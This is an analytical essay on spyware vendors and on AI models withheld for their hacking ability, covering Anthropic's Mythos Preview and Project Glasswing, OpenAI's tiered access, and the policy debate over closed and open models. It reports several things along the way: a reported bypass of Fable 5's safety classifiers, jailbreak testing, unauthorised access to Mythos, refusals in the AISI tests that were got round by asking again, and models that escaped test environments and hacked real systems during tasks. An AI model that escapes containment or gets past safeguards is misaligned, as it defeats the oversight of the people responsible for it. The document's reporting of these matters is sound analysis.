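NSO's chief executive testified in 2025 that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Another Israeli vendor, QuaDream, closed in 2023, shortly after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware. Pressure can damage particular companies, but it reduces spying only if their customers don't get spyware elsewhere.

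Suppose ten vendors each serve ten different governments, and sanctions put one vendor out of business. If eight of its ten customers switch to other vendors, 98 of the 100 governments still have spyware. Nobody knows what proportion of customers actually switch, but sanctions on a vendor don't reduce its customers' demand or budgets.

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), the best public map of the industry, linked 435 entities in 42 countries. Of these, 49 were vendors, and the rest were investors, suppliers, partners, holding companies, subsidiaries and individuals. A second edition in September 2025 raised the total to 561 entities in 46 countries. It also found 20 more American investors, bringing their number to 31, the most of any country.

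These figures do not prove that the market grew by 29%, because some of the new entries had been in business for years before researchers found them, and a single vendor with many holding companies can add several entries. The map also doesn't count sales or victims. It does show that Americans still invested in spyware vendors despite US blacklists, though an investor could reasonably think that buying a vendor with US government contracts is less risky than backing NSO was in 2021.

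Name changes make it even harder to count companies. Candiru had used five corporate names by 2021, and Hacking Team became Memento Labs after its emails leaked and a new owner took over. Google attributed 18 zero-days to spyware vendors in 2025, and although that count has problems, it is hard to reconcile with a collapsing industry. Restraints most likely made the business riskier and ruined a few companies without clearly reducing the total supply.

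### Defences that need no seller's cooperation

A phone maker can make attacks harder without knowing who sells the spyware or who bought it. In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode for people at high risk. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off link previews and disables some web features, which leaves attackers less software to target. In 2023 Citizen Lab found that phones in Lockdown Mode had displayed warnings when attackers tried to install Pegasus through Apple's Home software. Citizen Lab suspected that NSO later found a way to stop the warnings, but saw no case of that exploit succeeding against Lockdown Mode.

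Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on any device with Lockdown Mode switched on. Undetected infections could still exist, but Coruna's developers evidently took the mode seriously enough to avoid devices using it. Its main weakness is that owners have to turn it on and accept a less convenient phone, which people who don't expect to be targets probably won't do.

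Many exploits make a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Apple introduced an always-on defense against this, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The phone attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory and stops any program that tries to use that memory without the matching tag. Apple's system builds on an Arm chip design whose tags have 16 possible values, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 16 attempts. An exploit chain that needed two correct guesses would work about once in 256. Each failure also crashes a program, which may leave evidence for investigators.

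Apple tested the system against exploit chains from recent years and said it could not rebuild any of them to get around the defence. Apple was testing its own product, and attackers may find flaws that do not involve memory errors, or ways to learn the tags. Owners of older phones get no benefit until they buy a new one. But a spyware vendor cannot avoid the defence by changing its name or moving to another country, and its competitors face the same obstacle.

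Apple has sent warnings to spyware victims in more than 150 countries since 2021, and WhatsApp warned about 90 people in January 2025 that someone had targeted them with Paragon's Graphite spyware. A warning usually comes too late to prevent the first attack, but it can lead the victim to researchers who identify the exploit, so that the software's maker can patch it for everyone. The WhatsApp warnings also led to the Italian parliamentary inquiry and the end of Paragon's contracts in Italy. Apple and WhatsApp can send a warning without proving to a court how they detected the attack. However, a warning helps only if the victim notices it, and Stelios Kouloglou apparently did not notice his.

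## AI models withheld because they can hack

Apple can make its phones harder to break into, but it cannot control who writes exploits for them. An AI developer has some control over this because it can decide who uses a model that writes exploits. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

### What Mythos Preview could do

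*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a flaw, and left it to read the code and test its guesses. They gave each copy a different file to concentrate on, so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then checked the reports and dropped the trivial ones.

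The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw, which let an attacker crash machines remotely, had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found the flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning.

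The biggest change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. From flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. Mythos Preview still failed on some targets, including a flaw it had found in software that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate.

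The model's ability to hack came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to hack, so other developers who improve their models in the same way will probably get the ability too.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch and Anthropic would not describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. When Anthropic releases one of those reports, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April, but a match doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

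### From fifty organisations to the public

The first users belonged to Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers, but defenders now rely on them. The researchers expect AI to favour defenders eventually too, but think attackers could gain more at first if developers release models carelessly.

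On June 2 the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Samsung and NATO were among them, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac.

The public got a version called Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days after the first announcement, but with its hacking ability blocked. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects and pass them to an older model. Glasswing partners could use Fable 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, under the name Mythos 5.

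A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that the company did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that it knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic now considered its classifiers good enough. Bug bounty participants had spent over 1,000 hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a very broad range of requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a short trial.

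On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. According to Free Press Journal, the technique came from a report by Amazon, and Anthropic said a new classifier it had trained blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

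The recall showed how much control a developer has over a model that runs on its own servers. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence.

### OpenAI's vetted users

By then OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, had been public for weeks. OpenAI released it in late April, just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Security testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

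OpenAI let everyone use GPT-5.5 but limited what most people could do with it. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. If a user at the default level asks for an exploit for a published flaw to check that a patch works, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer checks. For users OpenAI has vetted for defensive work, it writes the exploit but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI began offering to defenders of critical infrastructure on May 7, will also run the exploit against a live website for authorised tests. OpenAI says this version is mainly more permissive and not much more capable.

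Vetted individuals using the most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing. Otherwise, a criminal who stole a defender's password would get the defender's permissions.

OpenAI's arrangement can reach far more defenders than a list of 50 organisations, but anyone who gets past the refusals can use nearly all of the model's ability. Anthropic accepted much the same risk when it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also working on a more standard way for vetted users to get Mythos 5, but had no clear timeline.

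### Found, confirmed, reported and patched

The head start helped only if people used it to fix flaws. In the first month, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software, but Anthropic did not give a total for how many they had fixed. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

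Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published a fuller record of what happened to those findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the position on May 22 for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security researchers had assessed it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
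| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainer | 530 |
| The maintainer had patched it | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports without an independent assessment because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had patched 14% of the total. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within its 90-day disclosure period, that it had probably missed some unannounced patches, and that maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

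The first explanation had become less convincing by the time Garrity (2026) published *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. About five months after the launch, Anthropic had 26,153 findings of all severities but had entered only 2,736 in its public ledger. Of these, 202 were fixed, 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed, and 191 had apparently not been reported yet. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 and marked two as duplicates. Its separate dashboard listed 421 patched findings, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. Even 421 is only 1.6% of all findings.

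Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated the severity of many flaws. Among findings for which the ledger gave both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and Samsung and Android's staff had disagreed about the Dolby flaw, but that does not easily explain such a large gap. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Given the later gap, that early sample was probably unrepresentative.

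Garrity is less convincing when he doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of assessed findings are real. He notes that the ledger lists more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, but withdrawing a mistaken report usually takes less time than fixing a real flaw, and withdrawals make up only 9% of the ledger.

Maintainers had patched 18 of the findings before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws. Delays in reporting are therefore a risk. Anthropic had more than 23,000 findings that it had not yet entered in the ledger. Many were minor or unconfirmed, and the company intended to report the real ones. Until it does, they resemble a stockpile, and anyone who stole the list would have thousands of leads.

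In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about how few flaws maintainers had patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, but offered no comparison. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, though these test the ability to carry out an attack more than the ability to find new flaws. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but that Mythos is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at developing exploits.

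The restricted model may therefore have mattered less than the number of people available to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic says users of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Those users were mostly companies fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers.

### Outsiders on the first day

Anthropic's control over access failed almost at once. A small group in a private online chat reportedly began using Mythos Preview on April 7, the day it was announced. The group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Its members were building simple websites with it, according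 to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. None of the reports suggests that the group copied the model's parameters, which Anthropic could not have taken back. A developer can close an account in minutes, but only if it knows that someone is misusing it, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

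David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The earlier calculation for exploits gives this some support. If each organisation has a 2% chance of letting an outsider in each year, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 64% for 50 organisations and 98% for 200, roughly the number after the June expansion. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he gave was how easily the chat group had got in.

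Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days of records for all use of models in this class. These records should make intruders easier to detect and show what they asked for.

### The NSA had it before CISA

While the chat group was using Mythos Preview, CISA, the agency that helps defend American civilian networks, reportedly had no access to it (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, Axios, April). An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do. Spokespeople for CISA and Anthropic declined to comment on the lack of access. Two days before that story, Axios's *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using the model, although the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

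Later reporting fits this account. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA was about to get access around June, but that federal technology leaders had complained privately that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on using the model. CISA itself may have caused the delay, since the administration had spent a year cutting the agency's capacity, but Axios could not establish whether that was the reason.

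The order matters because the NSA exploits flaws as well as fixing them. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a June report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive operations. If the report is correct, the company was helping government hackers while presenting Glasswing as a defensive programme.

### How soon anyone could download one

Anthropic's restrictions cannot protect people from an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and run it where no one can monitor them. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to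 ones that need a specialist. The second used simulated company networks. One had about 20 machines and required 32 steps to take over, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the network, but a full network run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again.

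AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its methods to get the most out of them. It also considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. Most importantly, the open-weight models had only caught up with Claude versions that came before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict how long they will take to match the jump in April. It planned to test another model, Kimi K3, after the expected release of its weights at the end of July.

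How much time the restrictions bought therefore depends on which later model one counts as the end of the head start:

| Event | Time after April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with safeguards | Just over 2 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, if AISI's gap holds | 4–7 months |
| Many other companies have similar models, by Anthropic's June forecast | About 8–14 months |

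The open-weight date probably matters most to defenders, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. About five months into the programme, near the middle of that range, Anthropic's records showed between 202 and 421 fixes in open-source software. Companies that could repair their own products benefited more from the extra time. Users then had to install the patches, and Axios reported that Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw.

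Restricting access to a model may also slow competitors that are trying to match it. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, and Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. Competitors have fewer answers to copy when a model has few users, but this matters less if they can learn from a public model such as GPT-5.5 instead.

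### The pause in November

By late November Anthropic was again holding models back from the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

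A pause at one company does not stop its rivals from releasing similar models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competitors often copy responsible practices, partly because they want to hire people who care about such practices. He also wants legislation, so he evidently does not expect setting an example to be enough.

Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped internal test environments, and some had hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, because the companies that made the models were still running them internally.

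## Does the exploit record argue for or against closed AI?

The exploit record supports a short restriction on a model like Mythos Preview better than a long one, and only under certain conditions. The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. The ability stays in few hands for long enough to be useful.
2. Those who have it use it better than the public would.
3. Someone spends the time fixing flaws.
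4. Leaks and abuse do less damage than open release would.

Governments can often keep an exploit secret for years, but they don't use that time to get the flaw fixed, because a fix would make the exploit useless. An AI developer's lead lasts only months, but its partners can spend those months fixing software.

### How long the lead lasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments cannot enforce "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and falling costs let more of them build capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent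 bottleneck for AI and think restrictions can delay its spread by a few months at most.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think advanced AI chips are a bottleneck. They want governments to treat the chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, inspections of data centres, and chips that can report which country they are in. They aim to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors. They do not expect to keep them from a rival superpower, because they think security that strict would cripple American companies.

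For that aim, the relevant lead is over open-weight models, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking. The two camps therefore disagree less about the time available than about what governments should do to extend it. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves call nonproliferation a way to gain time, not a permanent solution.

A few months may be enough for some purposes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that defenders might have needed only a few weeks against Mythos, because companies such as Mozilla could patch their own products quickly. They contrast this with biological weapons, where defenders would have to develop vaccines and stockpile equipment.

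Some critics doubt that Anthropic had much of a lead. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) describes research by the security company AISLE, which found that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE gave the models the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak point among millions of lines. Someone could get around that difficulty by giving a small model a whole program piece by piece, much as the successful phpIPAM test did.

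Anthropic's lead was larger in writing exploits. *Claude Mythos #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's defence of the restriction, cites a test in which Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The older Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes of the two least serious kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

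By that measure, Mythos was about twice as good at finding flaws, which is mostly what defenders need, and its lead in exploiting them was much larger. The restriction therefore withheld more from attackers than from defenders. But it also deprived defenders of working exploits, which help convince busy maintainers that a flaw is serious.

No such lead remains for flaws that developers have already fixed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim.

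### Whether the right people have it

In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares Mythos directly with government stockpiles. He argues that companies that maintain software almost always gain from fixing its flaws, while governments are the only fully legitimate actors with a reason to find flaws and hide them. Giving Mythos to Microsoft might lead the company to fix flaws that the American government has kept from it. Ball would accept some loss of American hacking ability in return for safer software.

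If Ball is right, the harm from stockpiles is weak evidence against Project Glasswing, because most of Glasswing's members want the flaws fixed. It is stronger evidence against giving spy agencies early access, as Anthropic reportedly did when the NSA got Mythos before CISA.

Restricting access also shuts out most defenders. Schneier and Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AI models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and worse on medical devices, industrial controllers and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks, but few of the defenders who could do the same work at the fifty or so chosen organisations. Schneier and Lie want more researchers and specialists to have access, which is different from releasing the model to everyone.

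Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent for releasing AI widely, because anyone can download them and defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading websites.

Fuzzers are a precedent for only part of what Mythos does. Mythos can both find a crash and work out how to exploit it, while a fuzzer leaves the second step to a skilled person. Metasploit is a closer match because it supplies finished exploits, and it has helped both criminals and the people who test defences.

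Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a technology should spread freely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think hacking favours attack wherever patches arrive late. Chrome gets frequent updates, but a power or water system may go unpatched for years because it has to keep running or because the company that made its software has closed.

That is a good reason to keep an attack tool from the public, but it also weakens the case for a short head start. A water plant that cannot install a patch for five years gains little if its operator learns of a flaw six months before attackers do. It needs protection that works without the patch, such as disconnecting its controls from the internet. Such measures are part of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, which means preparing systems to withstand and recover from an attack, whatever tool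 the attacker used.

### Whether anyone fixes the flaws

If defenders fix nothing, a restriction only postpones the attacks. Suppose a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, attackers with the new model will find 531. If defenders fix only 2%, attackers will find 886. Mozilla resembles the faster case, while the volunteer maintainers in Anthropic's public records look more like the slower one.

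Fixing software flaws does much good only if the supply of them is limited. The newsletter essay *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that it is, because with an endless supply Mythos would have found something like a thousand 27-year-old flaws in OpenBSD instead of one. If each flaw is harder to find than the last, early repairs leave less for attackers who get a similar model later.

The OpenBSD result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same search produced several dozen other findings. The essay suggests a better test would be counting the flaws that the next generation of models finds in programs earlier models have already searched.

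A head start also depends on people outside the AI company. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, argues that limited access helps defenders only if government agencies can quickly share what they learn. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from better infrastructure. Anthropic paid for much of Glasswing's early use, so restricting access need not take money from infrastructure. But officials who spend months arguing over who may use a model have less time to help hospitals that cannot patch their computers.

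### Leaks, abuse and lost benefits

A developer that searches for flaws has to protect both its model and its list of the flaws it has found. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Nolan cites the Shadow Brokers' leak as a warning about AI models, and the leak is also a direct precedent for what could happen if someone stole Anthropic's list of unreported flaws.

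The chance of a leak is still a poor reason to publish the model. A thief might share it with only a few attackers, but publication would give it to all of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower. DarkSword spread more widely after it leaked, which fits their view.

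Narayanan and Kapoor object that a policy built on restriction is brittle, because people who rely on it don't prepare for its failure. EternalBlue partly supports this, since Windows users had no reason to prepare for an exploit they had never heard of. But Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, so other organisations had some warning.

The comparison should count only the damage that release would add beyond what attackers can already do. Researchers call this marginal risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that policymakers have found it useful for comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones. In a hypothetical case, publishing a model would cause $1 billion of extra damage a month, and rivals will publish an equal model in six months. Keeping the model closed can then prevent at most $6 billion of damage. A 10% chance that it leaks at the start reduces the expected benefit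 to $5.4 billion. If defenders without access would have prevented $200 million of damage a month, or $1.2 billion over the six months, the net benefit is $4.2 billion.

If attackers already have good alternatives and publication would add only $200 million of damage a month, the same calculation gives a net loss of $120 million from restriction. The figures are arbitrary, but they show that restriction can be right for a model far ahead of the public ones and wrong for one that is only slightly better.

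Open weights have benefits besides defence. They let outside researchers study a model closely, which otherwise only staff at a few companies can do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if many products rely on one company's model, a weakness in it affects them all, much as worms once exploited the dominance of Windows. But a company can watch for misuse more easily when it runs the model itself. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also stress that nobody can undo an open release or stop attackers from removing the model's safeguards.

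### Who decides

Many critics object less to the restriction than to who imposed it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan he was struck by how much everyone relied on a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". Schneier and Lie think Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but should not decide alone which infrastructure gets defended first.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, answered an early version of this complaint. Structured access means letting people use a model within limits, without giving them a copy. Shevlane argues that open release gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. Communities can make rules about a model only if someone can still enforce them. Wide availability may also favour those who already have power, because they are better placed to use what is released.

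This is a good reply to the claim that publishing a model shares power equally, but it doesn't show that a company should hold the power instead. Shevlane suggests that governments could regulate access or independent bodies could set the standards.

Government control also has dangers. Ball fears that a regulator able to block releases would hoard models, and that politicians would abuse the power. The June 2026 order that took Mythos and Fable offline relied on export controls, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented step. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that under unclear rules, approval may depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on safety.

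Kapoor and Narayanan also argue mainly against government compulsion. They object to restrictions that rest on predicted harm, burden people who did not cause it and bypass normal lawmaking. A developer that delays its own release imposes no such restrictions on other companies. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

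### How an AI model differs from an exploit

Several differences make the exploit record an imperfect guide:

| Exploit | AI model | Effect on the case for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer keeps a working copy | A developer that hosts the model can log its use and withdraw access | Strengthens it |
| A patch stops a stolen copy from working | Nobody can recall stolen weights, which can go on finding new flaws | Strengthens the case against publishing, but makes theft more costly |
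| Others may take years to find the same flaw | Rivals can build a similar model within months without stealing anything | Weakens it |
| A stockpile loses value when someone fixes a flaw | A developer may profit from helping to fix flaws | Strengthens it |
| It has few uses besides breaking in | It has many harmless uses | Weakens it, because more people lose by it |

The closest match for a hosted AI model is hosted spyware, rather than an exploit sold outright, because the company can still cut a customer off. NSO has that power, but it has depended heavily on outsiders to discover abuse. Withdrawing access protects people only if the company looks for misuse and is willing to give up the income. AI developers have less excuse for missing misuse, because they can read the requests on their own servers, whereas NSO says it cannot see its customers' targets. But logs of defenders' requests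 also describe unfixed flaws, which gives attackers a reason to steal them.

An AI developer has a real but limited interest in getting flaws repaired. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with giving up the ability to hack almost anything. After the free credits run out, however, Glasswing partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that they send to the model and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic earns money when partners search for flaws, whether or not anyone fixes them. Its incentive is better than an exploit broker's, because Anthropic loses no money when a flaw is patched, but these fees do not pay for the slow work of getting patches written and installed.

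Stolen weights also lose value as defenders fix the flaws that the model can find, but this happens gradually, while a single patch can make an exploit useless on every updated device.

### Rules borrowed from the exploit world

An equities process for AI developers could be simpler than the government's. Officials weigh each flaw because they might want to use it, but a developer working on defence has no good reason to keep one secret, so it could be required to report every flaw it confirms. An outside board would help with the harder decision of when to release the model. The process should avoid two weaknesses of the American one, which exempts flaws under nondisclosure agreements and doesn't publish how many flaws agencies keep.

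Schneier and Lie want independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, including how often a model raises false alarms. Ball proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, check developers' safety claims. Ball is affiliated with a non-profit that promotes similar legislation, but the proposal addresses a real conflict of interest, since some of the agencies that might otherwise do the checking also want to hack.

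Customer checks have a precedent in biology, where companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors would give verified researchers abilities that new anonymous accounts lack, and bar anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. A check at the time of sale is not enough, because the exploit broker Netragard knew who Hacking Team's customers were and sold to it anyway. An AI developer can keep checking its customers after it grants them access.

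The checks must also be quick enough for small organisations to pass. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defenders should use these models widely, through trusted-access programmes, and have effective ways to repair the flaws they find. If only large companies can get approval, the least help will go to the schools and hospitals with the weakest defences.

Disclosure deadlines carry over less easily. Anthropic plans to publish full details of a flaw 135 days after reporting it privately, slightly longer than Project Zero allows. Keeping a flaw secret for that long is now hard, because a careless remark can give it away almost as surely as the full report. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

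OpenAI has proposed a procedure based on its experience with PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found a critical PHP flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company Wiz independently found and reported both of the flaws that PHP's maintainers later fixed. Over two months, OpenAI and companies such as Cloudflare helped the maintainers and prepared protections before the details became public. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the resulting procedure has five stages and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

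That is sensible, because each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. But the plan still needs a deadline, since Wiz's discovery shows that others may find the same flaw while the maintainers work. Developers also need a deadline for reporting a flaw after confirming it. Anthropic's backlog of unreported findings would then shrink faster or at least become visible. Each report should include a tested patch where possible, to spare overworked maintainers.

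Timed release applies a disclosure deadline to the model itself. Ball would have government bodies test how well a new model finds flaws and delay its general release if it scores above a threshold. The threshold would be at least the score of the best open-weight model, and would rise whenever a better one appeared. The restriction would therefore end once anyone could download an equally capable model, since withholding it would then protect few people.

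Ball suggests scoring a model with all its safeguards, with only those built into the model, and with none, then averaging the results. An average could hide the score that matters, because the score without safeguards shows what a thief would get, while the score with all of them is more relevant to ordinary customers.

The American government took a step in this direction with the voluntary 30-day review in its June executive order. But the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the government had not yet written the tests that decide which models qualify, and may keep them classified. If it does, outsiders could not tell whether officials had held a model back because it was dangerous or because they wanted to use it first.

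Open-weight models need a stricter test, because their release cannot be undone. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first host it for a few months and give defenders early access. Defenders could then fix some of the flaws the model finds before attackers have their own copy.
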